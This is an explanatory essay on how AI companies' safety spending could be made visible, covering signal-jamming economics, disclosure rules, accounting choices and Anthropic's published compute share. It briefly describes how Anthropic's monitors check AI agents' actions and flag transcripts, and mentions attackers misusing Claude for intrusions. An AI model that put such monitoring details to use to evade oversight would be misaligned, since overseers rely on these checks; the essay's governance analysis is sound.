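# Making AI companies' safety spending visible: disclosure rules, compute pledges and how to check them

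## Why does it matter whether outsiders can see what an AI company spends on safety?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence also pay people to make it safe. These staff test new models for dangerous abilities, study whether a model might deceive its users or evade its controls, and build safeguards against misuse. Their work also requires compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI systems. Companies usually measure compute in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). A company's safety spending is the staff, money and compute it devotes to making its AI systems safe, though people disagree about what should count.

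Outsiders who want a single number usually ask for a company's safety headcount or its safety share. Safety headcount is the number of staff who work mainly on safety. Safety share is safety compute divided by a stated total, such as all research compute or all the compute the company uses, and the choice of total can change the result a great deal. The company could instead use the same people and chips to serve paying customers or to do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable rather than safer.

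Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, know these figures and mostly keep them private. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Other proposals would remove the company's choice, such as a disclosure mandate, which is a legal duty to report specified facts to the public or to a regulator. The case for any such measure rests on the economic claim that secrecy changes how much a company spends, as well as how much outsiders know about that spending.

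### Cutting what nobody sees

Suppose a safety team at an AI company wants several weeks on a large cluster of chips to test whether a safeguard holds up against determined attackers. It is near the end of a quarter, and if the manager says no, the chips can go to a product that customers pay for, which makes the quarter's results look better. Nobody outside the company learns that the test never ran. Skipping it somewhat raises the chance of an accident, which may come years later or never.

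One objection is that investors are not stupid, so if cutting safety work makes a company worth less, a manager who wants a high share price should not cut it. The economist Michael Jensen made a similar argument about long-term investment in general in 1986. He attributed short-sighted management to managers who held too little stock or misunderstood what moves share prices.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) shows the flaw in this reply. In its model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which changes gradually over the years, and a temporary part, which is that year's luck. Neither investors nor managers can see the two parts separately, so investors sensibly treat high earnings today as a sign of high earnings later. A manager can raise this year's total by "borrowing" from next year, which means skipping an investment that would have more than paid for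 itself. Investors can't see how much the manager borrows. Stein's examples are everyday investments, such as extra staff to look after clients, whose cost is hard to tell apart from ordinary operating expenses.

Signal jamming is economists' term for taking a hidden action, such as cutting unseen spending, to improve a figure by which outsiders judge the company. If investors trusted managers never to do this, a manager who made a small hidden cut would get full credit for the higher earnings, so managers would make such cuts. Investors can work this out, so they expect some hidden cuts and discount reported earnings to match. But then a manager who makes no cuts has their earnings discounted anyway, which gives them an incentive to cut.

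The situation settles when managers borrow as much as investors expect. Investors are not fooled and the share price is right on average, but the company is poorer than it needed to be. Stein likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Everyone would prefer no borrowing and no suspicion, but that cannot last, because once investors trust managers, managers gain by borrowing.

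Stein's condition for the resting point is

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here b is the amount borrowed, and c′(b) is how much next year's earnings fall for the last dollar borrowed. The discount rate is r, π is the fraction of the manager's shares sold at today's price, and α measures how much current earnings move investors' forecasts. When π is zero, the right-hand side falls to 1 + r and the manager borrows nothing. As π or α rises, the manager will give up more of next year's earnings to show one extra dollar now.

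### An illustration with numbers

The illustrative model below adapts Stein's. It keeps the logic but has only one period, and safety spending replaces the hidden investment.

Current earnings: e = q + noise − s

Long-run value to owners: Kq − s + B(s)

In the model, q is the company's lasting quality and s is its safety spending. Quality earns money year after year, so its full value is K times q. If K = 10, one unit of lasting quality is worth ten units of a single year's earnings. B(s) is what the owners eventually gain from safety spending because it spares them accidents and their consequences. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst suggests what those consequences might be for shareholders: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damaged trust among business customers. The next unit of safety spending adds B′(s),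 and each unit adds less than the one before.

B(s) counts only benefits to owners. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Much of the harm from such an incident would fall on people who own no shares, so the amount of safety spending that is best for owners may still be too little for everyone else.

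The manager puts weight w on today's share price and 1 − w on long-run value. Investors see earnings but not quality, q. When earnings beat expectations by one unit, investors raise their estimate of q by only a fraction m, because some of any surprise is noise.

Take first the case in which investors cannot see s, and let the manager consider one more unit of safety spending. Earnings drop by one. Investors don't know why, so they lower their estimate of quality by m, and the share price falls by Km. The manager feels wKm of that. On the other side, long-run value changes by B′(s) − 1, the benefit of the extra unit minus its cost, and the manager feels 1 − w of this. The benefit does nothing for today's price, because the price already includes whatever safety spending investors assume is going on and cannot respond to spending they don't see. The manager stops where the two sides balance:

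(1 − w)(B′(s) − 1) = wKm, which rearranges to B′(s) = 1 + wKm / (1 − w)

The 1 is the real cost of a unit of safety, and the rest of the expression is the penalty a company bears for looking worse than it is.

If investors can see s, they add it back to earnings before judging quality, so safety spending no longer lowers their estimate of q. They also count its benefit. Today's price and long-run value then both change by B′(s) − 1 with each extra unit of spending, so the manager doesn't have to trade one off against the other and spends until B′(s) = 1. This holds for any w, however much the manager cares about the share price.

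For example, let B(s) = 2√s, so that B′(s) = 1/√s, and take w = 0.2, K = 10 and m = 0.5. The penalty is 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 / 0.8, or 1.25. When spending is hidden, the manager stops where 1/√s = 2.25, at s of about 0.20, compared with s = 1 when investors can see it. Hiding the spending therefore reduces it by about four-fifths, even though the manager gives today's share price only a fifth of the weight. The value of safety spending to the owners, after costs, falls from 1 to about 0.69.

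A well-meaning manager who spends the full amount, 1, when investors expect 0.20 ends up worse off. Earnings come in 0.80 below expectation, so investors cut their estimate of quality by 0.40 and the share price falls by about 4. Long-run value rises by only 0.31. With the weights the manager gives to each, the fall in share price is a loss of about 0.80 and the rise in long-run value is a gain of about 0.25. If investors had instead expected 1, a manager who secretly cut spending to 0.20 would come out ahead by the same margin.

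The result is sensitive to the inputs. If current earnings are a weak signal of quality (m = 0.1), hidden spending rises to 0.64. If the manager cares equally about today's price and the long run (w = 0.5), it falls to about 0.03.

One assumption in the visible case is generous: investors know what safety spending is worth. Suppose instead that they see it and consider it money down the drain. Each unit then lowers the share price by its cost of one, and the manager stops where B′(s) = 1/(1 − w), at s = 0.64. That is short of 1 but more than three times the hidden amount. So even investors who care nothing for safety do some good by seeing the spending, because they stop mistaking it for a weak business. (Seeing only some of it is another matter: Guttman, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Investment Decisions, Voluntary Disclosure, Myopia, and Bounded Inefficiency*, find that a manager may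 choose an inferior project because its value is the one the manager can credibly disclose.)

### How well the argument fits AI companies

The model assumes a manager who cares about the company's current valuation, whether that is its share price or the price at its next funding round. Stein suggests that a manager might care because a low price makes a takeover more likely, the company may need to sell new shares, existing shareholders may need cash, or the manager's pay may depend on the price.

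Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to go public, shows that these reasons can apply unequally to the same company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a public purpose. A hostile takeover looks nearly impossible, which ought to lower w.

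However, Anthropic's need for capital gives it reason to care this year what investors think of it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at $895.4 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its money on hand at $131 billion, about a seventh of that. The rest has to come from customers or investors, so the company may need to go back to investors for more.

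Signal jamming also depends on m, how much investors learn from current results. Stein expected it to be weaker at start-ups, whose eventual earnings may depend on a product that does not exist yet. AI developers are somewhat like this. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and Rijo traces the swing to $5 billion of short-term compute. An investor would be unwise to infer much about a company's lasting quality from a result that one purchasing decision can turn from profit to loss.

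But investors may watch something other than earnings. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that choose between pursuing growth and profit margins, and investors who shift their attention between the two. At an AI company, investors might watch revenue growth or how the newest model compares with its rivals. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered poor by the company's standards, and its value in prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. He thought the fall was small because traders already knew that the company's models had been struggling against competitors.

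That is weak evidence, since it is one movement in one kind of market, but it suggests that people who value AI companies revise their estimates based on current sales and model quality. A company can improve either by taking chips from a safety test and using them to serve customers this quarter or to help train a stronger model for the next.

Stein's reasoning also implies that being part of a large, mature company, as Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, has two opposing effects on an AI laboratory. The parent has plenty of cash, so it is under less pressure to impress investors. But investors learn more from its current earnings than from a start-up's, which adds to the pressure and may lead the parent to cut the laboratory's budget to improve its own results. Stein describes these effects for a biotechnology firm merged into an older business and leaves open which is larger.

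The evidence that managers really behave this way is weaker than the theory's fame would suggest. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) notes that surveys and anecdotes support the idea that earnings targets discourage long-term investment, but that large-scale, well-identified evidence of big losses in company value remains limited. This is partly because, as Stein observed, managers are least likely to sacrifice the investments that accounts record most accurately, such as plant and equipment, so researchers who rely on accounts tend to miss the cuts.

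Share prices are not much help either in judging whether a company invests enough. Earlier research had found that prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, and Jensen took this as a sign that managers have no reason to underinvest. Stein answered that short-sighted managers approve only exceptionally good projects, so investors welcome the few that go ahead. By the same logic, a jump in an AI company's share price when it announced a new safety laboratory would not show that the company had been spending enough.

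The 2026 paper uses a 2003 trading scandal among American mutual funds as a test. The scandal put pressure on the share prices of companies those funds owned, for reasons that plausibly had nothing to do with the companies. Companies in which the implicated funds held larger stakes were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts by cutting research and development. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* interprets these cuts as a signal to investors, with managers who knew that their trouble was temporary underinvesting to demonstrate financial strength. On that interpretation, investors learn something from the cuts, whereas under pure signal jamming they learn nothing. The finding supports the idea that managers trim long-term work to protect a headline number. But these managers cut research and development even though accounts commonly report it separately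 from other expenses, so making a safety budget visible does not guarantee that it will be protected.

Stein's one case study points to a similar risk. Analog Devices, an American chip maker, set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in young technology firms. At first the accounts showed those stakes at cost, and the young firms' losses did not affect Analog's reported earnings. A change in accounting standards in 1985 brought the losses into Analog's results on a separate line, where they averaged 18% of profits over the next three years. The subsidiary's yearly investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, even though investors could see from the separate line exactly where the money went. Analog's in-house research budget kept growing. Stein asked for a broader study before anyone generalised from this single company.

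### Seeing and checking

So far, "visible" has covered two ideas that economists distinguish. Spending is observable if outsiders can see it, and verifiable if an outsider can check it well enough to hold the company to it, for example in court. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) illustrates the difference with a research unit that works for a client. Both sides can tell whether the unit has come up with something useful, but a judge cannot, so a contract that pays for usefulness is hard to enforce.

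A well-connected researcher might notice that an AI company's safety team has lost its best people and stopped publishing, and might be right to conclude that the company has lost interest in safety. But none of that would prove a breach of contract. By contrast, a log of chip-hours that an auditor can inspect can be good evidence, even if the public never sees it.

Whether outsiders must be able to verify safety spending or only see it depends on the purpose. To undo signal jamming, investors only have to see the spending and believe what they see, even if it could not be proved in court. A promise to devote a fixed share of compute to safety, or a law with fines attached, only works if someone can verify the spending. Tirole adds that a cleverly designed contract can often get the parties to reveal what a court could not find out for itself. But this generally requires that several parties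 observed it, and often only the company observes its safety spending.

That leaves outsiders relying on what the company tells them, but a manager who can hide a cut can also announce spending that never took place. If investors in the earlier illustration believe whatever figure the manager announces, the manager can spend 0.20 and announce 1. Investors then add back 1 to earnings when they should add back 0.20, conclude that the business is better than it is, and credit the company with safety benefits it will never get. The share price rises by about 4.3, and the announcement costs nothing. The manager has no reason to stop at 1, because in this example each further unit of imaginary spending raises the price on balance.

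If an announcement about safety spending costs nothing to make and nobody can check it, a careless company will make the same one as a careful company. Investors can anticipate this, so they learn little from the announcement. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A related term, safetywashing, means presenting work or spending as safety effort when it adds little safety.

To check its own figures, Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, monitor measures such as its division of compute. Without a check, the manager who spends 1 and says so is no better off than one who says nothing. Investors still assume 0.20 and read the shortfall in earnings as a sign of a weaker company, so the manager has the same reason as before to cut spending.

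## What should count as safety spending?

Suppose an AI company uses a few engineers, some money and some chip-hours to train its chatbot to refuse requests for help with crimes. This makes the chatbot safer and probably also easier to sell to a bank. Before an outsider can check the company's figure for safety spending, someone has to decide whether to count work like this. If safety is a small part of total spending, a few such decisions can double the figure.

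### Staff, money and compute

Safety headcount captures work that depends more on judgement than on computing power, such as deciding what a model should refuse, or reading test results and arguing that a launch should wait. But it measures part-time work poorly. Ten engineers who each spend 60% of their time on safety count as ten, while ten who spend 40% count as none, although the second group does two-thirds as much safety work. A company can also very easily raise its headcount without changing anyone's work, by moving a team that makes its product more reliable for customers into the safety department.

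AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are making headcount a less reliable measure of how much work gets done. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The estimate covers all of the company's AI research and development, but if safety work is changing in the same way, a team of constant size may get through far more than it did half a year earlier. A company could also halve its safety staff and say that agents had taken over their work, and outsiders could not check that claim from headcount alone.

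Money measures people, chips and contractors in one unit, so in principle it is the most complete of the three measures, but outsiders can't get the figures. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, breaks down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. The breakdown has no line for safety, and Epoch could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic.

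Reported safety spending can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Epoch AI's totals include pay in shares, so a company that grants its safety staff the same number of shares after its share price has doubled will appear to spend more on safety. Shared costs can vary the total even more, because the company must decide how much of its rent, management and data centre costs to charge to the safety budget, and several answers are defensible.

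Compute use is easier to audit than job titles. A company can relabel a computing job in its logs as easily as it can change an employee's title, but an auditor can read the code and data behind the computing job. However, much safety work needs little compute. When Anthropic published its own division of compute, it warned that the compute share does not show the whole safety effort, because safety research usually uses far fewer chips than training a frontier model, IT之家 reports.

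The measures can also diverge depending on how a company chooses to do the work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, note that data written by people is expensive and uses no compute, while data written by machines is cheap and uses a lot. Similarly, paying outside experts to attack a model for a month costs a lot of money and uses few chip-hours, while having another model attack it costs little and uses many. Casper and colleagues want regulators to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that a developer can't get around one by shifting to the other. By the same reasoning, a company that reports its safety effort should publish at least two of the three measures.

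A company can measure compute in chip-hours or in operations, the calculations its chips perform. Epoch AI notes that research experiments use chips less fully than final training runs, because researchers wait between runs, debug and lose jobs to failures. The same is presumably true of safety experiments, so they would look larger relative to final training runs when measured in chip-hours than in operations.

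### Training that makes a model both safer and more useful

Companies train chat models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This training teaches a model to follow instructions and can teach it to avoid harmful replies. Researchers have often classed it as alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend. But people also prefer clever answers, so the same training makes the model more capable.

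In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) brought some data to the argument over whether this was safety work. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then gave each model a capabilities score, using the single weighted combination of test scores along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by results on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale where 100% means the same order and 0% means no relation.

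Scores on MT-Bench, in which AI judges rate a model's answers to 80 questions, had a 78.7% correlation with general ability. For Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote between two anonymous models, the correlation was 62.1%. The correlations with training compute were almost the same (79.8% and 61.5%). Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low. These two alignment benchmarks tracked general ability about as well as tests of general ability tracked each other, which was 67.5% on average. A company could therefore raise its alignment score by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

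The test is a limited guide to spending. It compares finished models, so it cannot show what any particular chip-hour achieved. Ren and colleagues themselves warn that a low match does not make a benchmark good. A protection with a high match can still be useful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses after each reply whether the conversation involves a harmful request. The assessments get better as the model gets smarter, so they would probably fare badly on a test of this kind, yet the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. The sensible inference from Ren and colleagues is only that if a safety property improves anyway as models grow, a company should not count the cost of growing them as safety spending.

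The percentages are out of date, since current models are far more capable than Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which had among the highest capabilities scores in the sample. The difficulty remains, but it now concerns accounting rather than benchmarks. In 2025, Casper and colleagues cited safetywashing as a reason regulators will struggle to tell which work only reduces risk. By November 2026, people who wanted to slow AI development by limiting compute needed a rule for classifying every large computing job a company runs.

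### Rules for doubtful work

Casper and colleagues propose accounting rules for laws that apply only to models whose development took more than a set amount of money or compute. A developer near the threshold has a reason to report a low total, so their starting rule is to count everything technical that went into the model, including data preparation, abandoned versions and any helper models. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model but left out the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned.

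Casper and colleagues exempt some safety work from the count, because otherwise a developer could get under the threshold by skipping it. The work qualifies only if the developer does it solely to reduce risks to society and it does not also make the model more capable. Their examples are removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing it for national security risks. A developer that claims the exemption has to justify it in an itemised report that an auditor can examine. Their definition of development excludes human labour, so staff are not counted.

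Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start from the other end. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI progress, here by restricting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, so they need to define that use and can leave the rest alone. They set three requirements:

- Cutting compute for capabilities activities has to slow AI progress substantially.
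- This has to stay true when companies change or redescribe their work to escape the label.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

Westover and Sheffield admit that calling everything an AI company does a capabilities activity would meet all three. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to use their remaining compute on safety and lets them keep giving outsiders access to their models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. If the narrower definition proves too hard to enforce, they would drop the exemption for "narrow safety activities", the one for "narrow product development", or both.

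When in doubt, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research pass as something else. Wrong exemptions can multiply once companies respond to the rule. Say a company has a cap on capabilities research and five units of doubtful work. If the classifier wrongly counts them toward the cap, the company loses room for five units of other work. If the classifier wrongly exempts them, the company learns which description gets work exempted and may have fifteen units that fit it the next month. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses very little compute as negligible, whatever its classification.

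Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, distinguish safety from capabilities in a similar way. They count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if the work also improves safety. Training on human preferences would therefore count as capabilities compute.

Companies have a reason to call work "safety" whether the label keeps a model under a legal threshold, frees compute from a cap or raises a published safety share, and this favours a strict rule in all three cases. But under a strict rule, a company that wants to raise its safety share also has a reason to choose safety work that has no other use, even where a method that has other uses would protect people better. The exemption for small jobs also suits a safety share less well than a capabilities total, because jobs of a few chip-hours hardly affect the capabilities total but may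 be a large part of the safety effort.

### Filters, security, tests and agents

**Misuse filters** are programs that check customers' conversations for attempts to do harm. They help protect the public from misuse such as a 2025 campaign, described by Zhang and colleagues, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to attempt intrusions into about thirty organisations. They are also part of the cost of running a service, and that cost grows with the number of customers. Dean and Larsen give them a separate line, which seems right, but the amount on that line is a poor measure of how much protection the filters provide. Self-assessment, in which the model judges its own conversation, takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read a short instruction and write a few words. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78%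 of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A company that replaced an expensive filter with a cheaper one like this might lose little protection but see its safety share fall.

**Security** shows why the two conditions set by Casper and colleagues need to be separate. Thieves who steal a model can run it without the company's filters, so guarding it protects the public. Security meets the second condition because it doesn't make the model more capable, but it arguably fails the first because the company would guard its most valuable property even if it cared nothing for the public. Counting all security spending as safety would credit the company for protecting its own property, while excluding it all would ignore a real defence. One compromise is to count only spending that goes beyond ordinary commercial protection,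 though someone would have to define what is ordinary.

**Evaluations**, or tests of what a model can do or tends to do, may count as safety work or capabilities work depending on how they are used. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon is safety work, but testing its programming skill may help researchers choose which version to develop further. Casper and colleagues count this cycle of training and testing as part of making the model. Dean and Larsen class evaluations as internal use of models, which they divide by whether the work significantly affects capabilities. Some tests fit both categories, as when a company measures hacking ability to judge the danger and then uses the score to improve the next model.

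Anthropic **monitors its AI agents** in two stages, according to IT之家. One system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly one in 47,000. Another system reads what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. Headcount would capture little of this effort, since machines do nearly all of it. Compute would capture it but can mislead. If agents do twice as much capabilities research, the monitors have twice as much to read, and "safety compute" doubles because the company is taking on more of the risk that monitoring is meant to catch.

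**Safety research by agents** is easier to classify, at least in principle. An agent uses safety compute when it builds a test for deception, and capabilities compute if it then switches to improving a training method. Comparing one year with another is harder. When agents take over work that people used to do, safety compute rises and headcount falls, even if the amount of safety work stays the same.

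A company could avoid most of these arguments by reporting separate spending figures for research that only reduces risk, work that reduces risk but also has other effects, customer filters, security, and monitoring of its own agents. Readers could then add up the categories they count as safety.

### Dividing by what?

Dean and Larsen's proposal includes an invented example of how a company might divide its compute, which shows how much a safety share depends on the total:

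| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% |
| Misuse filters | 4% |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Their headline figure for capabilities is 66%, because they add the 2% of customer use that feeds into training to the 64%. "Other research" is research with minimal effects on capabilities, and in Larsen and Dean's blog copy of the proposal (2026) it doubles as the name for safety research. That is generous, since research can be useless for capabilities without making anything safer. If one accepts it anyway, the same company has at least five safety shares:

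| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Other research (4) | All compute except idle (93) | 4.3% |
| Other research (4) | Research compute (64 + 4 = 68) | 5.9% |
| Other research and filters (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Other research and filters (8) | Research compute and filters (72) | 11.1% |

A company that wanted to look good could count the filters as safety work but leave them out of the total, and report 8 out of 68, or 11.8%.

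Classification matters even more than the total. Suppose the company argues that 5 of the 64 percentage points of compute it reports as capabilities research are safety training. Capabilities research would fall to 59%, a change few people would notice, but safety research would rise from 4% to 9%. A classification error too small to matter to someone who wants to slow AI down can therefore more than double the figure someone else uses to judge safety.

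The shares also change differently as the company gains customers. Suppose it buys enough chips to double the compute it uses for customer service and filters, and leaves all its research unchanged. Its total compute rises from 100 units to 125. Safety research falls from 4% of all compute to 3.2%, safety research plus filters rises from 8% to 9.6%, and safety research as a share of all research stays at 5.9%.

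Research compute is the better total for judging how a company balances safety against capabilities, because sales don't affect it. But safety's share of research compute can rise simply because capabilities research shrinks. In the proposal's second example, the company has moved chips away from capabilities research, which now gets 19% of all compute, while other research gets 11% and customers get 51%. Safety research has grown from 4% of all compute to 11%, somewhat less than threefold, but from 5.9% of research compute to about 37%, more than sixfold. If the company had given all the freed chips to customers and kept safety research at 4% of all compute, safety's share of research compute would still have nearly tripled, to about 17%. Readers therefore also need the chip-hours to tell whether safety work has grown.

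Finally, "all compute" needs a definition. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of their chips and others receive an allocation from a parent company. Google DeepMind receives its compute from Google, which also rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic. If Google DeepMind divided its safety compute by all the compute Google owns, the total would include chips that Anthropic uses to train and run Claude.

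## What do AI companies reveal about their safety spending today?

Anthropic is the only frontier developer known to have published the share of its resources that goes to safety. On 17 September 2026 it reported that safety research had used about 6% of the compute it devoted to AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

The figure came out of an argument for slowing AI development, rather than one about safety spending. A few days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the leading developers to slow down together. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company then offered three measures that could help the public follow such a slowdown: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. Anthropic chose compute partly because it considers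 it one of the easiest inputs to verify. Safety payroll figures are of little use to someone who wants to slow AI down, which may be why the disclosure covers chips but not staff or money.

### One week in July

The 6% is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also left the compute that runs misuse filters out of its safety count, along with work that makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen favour the same strict rule for work that does both. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because of these exclusions. That is fair, but the figure also depends on the company having labelled the remaining jobs correctly.

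Anthropic also reported that safety accounted for about 12% of the research and development that relies on AI to do the work. A company that only wanted to look good could have published just that figure.

Together, the two figures imply that AI-based work used about half of all research compute or less, since safety's 12% of any larger share would exceed the 6% it used in total. Safety's share of the remaining compute must also have been lower than 6%. For example, if AI-based work used 30 of every 100 chip-hours, safety would have had 3.6 of those 30 and 2.4 of the other 70, or about 3.4%. A likely reason for the lower share is that the remainder includes the big training runs, which the strict rule counts as capabilities research even if they also teach a model to behave.

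Epoch AI estimates that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. If that was still true in July 2026, safety research used between 3% and 6% of all the company's compute. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 at $6.8 billion, so if the same share had applied throughout 2025, safety research would have used roughly $200 million to $400 million worth of compute. The bill has since grown enormously, and safety spending has probably grown with it. The dollar estimate is rough because it applies a 2026 share to 2025 spending, and it leaves out salaries.

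Data from a single week shows only the rough size of safety's share of research compute. Suppose safety research uses a steady 6 units of compute a week, out of a usual total of 100 for all research. If a large training run raises the total to 150 one week, the safety share falls to 4%. If the total drops to 60 in a quiet week between runs, the share rises to 10%. A reader who saw 4% in one snapshot and 10% in the next might conclude that the company had more than doubled its safety effort, even though the safety work hadn't changed.

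Anthropic also published the figure about two months after the week it covers, when it already knew that week's result. Nothing suggests that it picked a flattering week, but a company could do so, and a company that knew in advance which week would be reported could move safety jobs into it.

A single snapshot also does little to reduce the incentive to cut hidden spending. A manager who took chips away from the safety team in October would have gained as much as if there had been no snapshot, because investors would still have been looking at July's figures.

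In September, readers had only Anthropic's word for the figure, because the embedded evaluators it had in mind were still only a plan. IT之家 adds that Anthropic regards the measures as prototypes, and that comparing laboratories would take common methods and independent checks. Alongside the figure, Anthropic published a measure of how much research AI does. The method may well be sound, but it relies on the company's own records and its own models' judgement. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was.

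*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes a fuller form of disclosure. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would verify the reports. Lifland would like the results to be public but does not think they have to be, because the purpose is to enforce limits on AI development and only the auditors need the figures for that. Addressing the problem of hidden cuts would require showing the figures to investors too.

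### What company accounts show

Anthropic filed its registration statement for a stock market listing with the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their finances, but American accounting rules require little that would reveal safety spending. A company must disclose the total it charged to research and development in each period, but not what the research was for. The cost of testing whether a model deceives its users can therefore be included in the same total as the cost of training the next model.

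A newer rule requires public companies to break their main expense lines down into types of cost, such as pay and depreciation, starting with financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. Readers will then be able to see roughly how much of an AI company's research spending goes to staff, but not how many of those staff work on safety. The securities regulator also requires companies to state how many people they employ and to describe any staffing measures they use to run the business, if these matter to investors. A company that used safety headcount to run its business might therefore have to publish it, but the company itself first judges whether the number matters to investors.

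The rule on business segments could even backfire by discouraging AI companies from tracking safety costs separately. It is meant to show investors what managers see, so it requires a company to disclose significant expenses that its top decision-maker regularly receives as part of a segment's profit figures. If an AI company's chief executive regularly received a separate figure for safety costs this way, and the amount were large enough, the company would have to publish it. The company can avoid this by never preparing that figure.

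Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety closely, went through Anthropic's filing and listed ten main takeaways. They cover cash, profit, compute commitments and control of the company, and none gives a figure for safety staff, spending or compute. He was struck by the filing's tone on safety. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. This is one reader's impression, but a company would behave this way if it expected investors to see safety spending as wasted.

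The filing did not contain full results for the third quarter, and some commentators accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz disagreed. He argued that 26 days was too short to prepare such accounts and that much of the information could be worked out anyway, and he expected the results in the next amendment. People could argue about the missing quarter because everyone knew that the figures were due. No one can make the same complaint about a missing safety budget, because accounting rules never require a company to disclose one.

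Anthropic has also promised to publish a public benefit report every year. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against its charter under five headings, the first of which is the goal that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that the public is owed an "honest accounting" and offers numbers as evidence, such as more than 33,000 serious software flaws that defenders found with Claude's help. These numbers measure results rather than the resources spent on safety. Reporting results is reasonable in part, because the public benefits from them. But safety work often succeeds by preventing accidents, and a company cannot count the accidents it prevented.

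Outsiders can learn even less from company accounts when a developer belongs to a larger company. For 2024, Alphabet reported spending $49.3 billion on research and development, and Meta $43.9 billion. A safety budget of $200 million would be less than half a percent of either total, so the parent could double or abolish it without visibly changing the total. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, also builds rockets and satellites, so a research total for the whole company would combine spending on those with spending on AI models.

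### What the other developers publish

OpenAI made the best-known commitment in 2023, when it promised 20% of its compute to a safety team, but a promise does not show how much compute the company used for safety. OpenAI has published its total computing capacity, measured by electrical power, which according to Epoch AI rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 at the end of 2025. In November 2026 it published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Outsiders can therefore follow how fast OpenAI is growing and how quickly its base models improve, but they have no comparable data over time for safety.

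Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded "in kind" to that second disclosure the following month by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. The exchange suggests that one company's openness can prompt another's, at least when both want a shared measure. No other company is known to have responded to Anthropic's safety share by publishing its own. In November, two months after Anthropic's figure appeared, Dean and Larsen used an invented company to illustrate a full disclosure.

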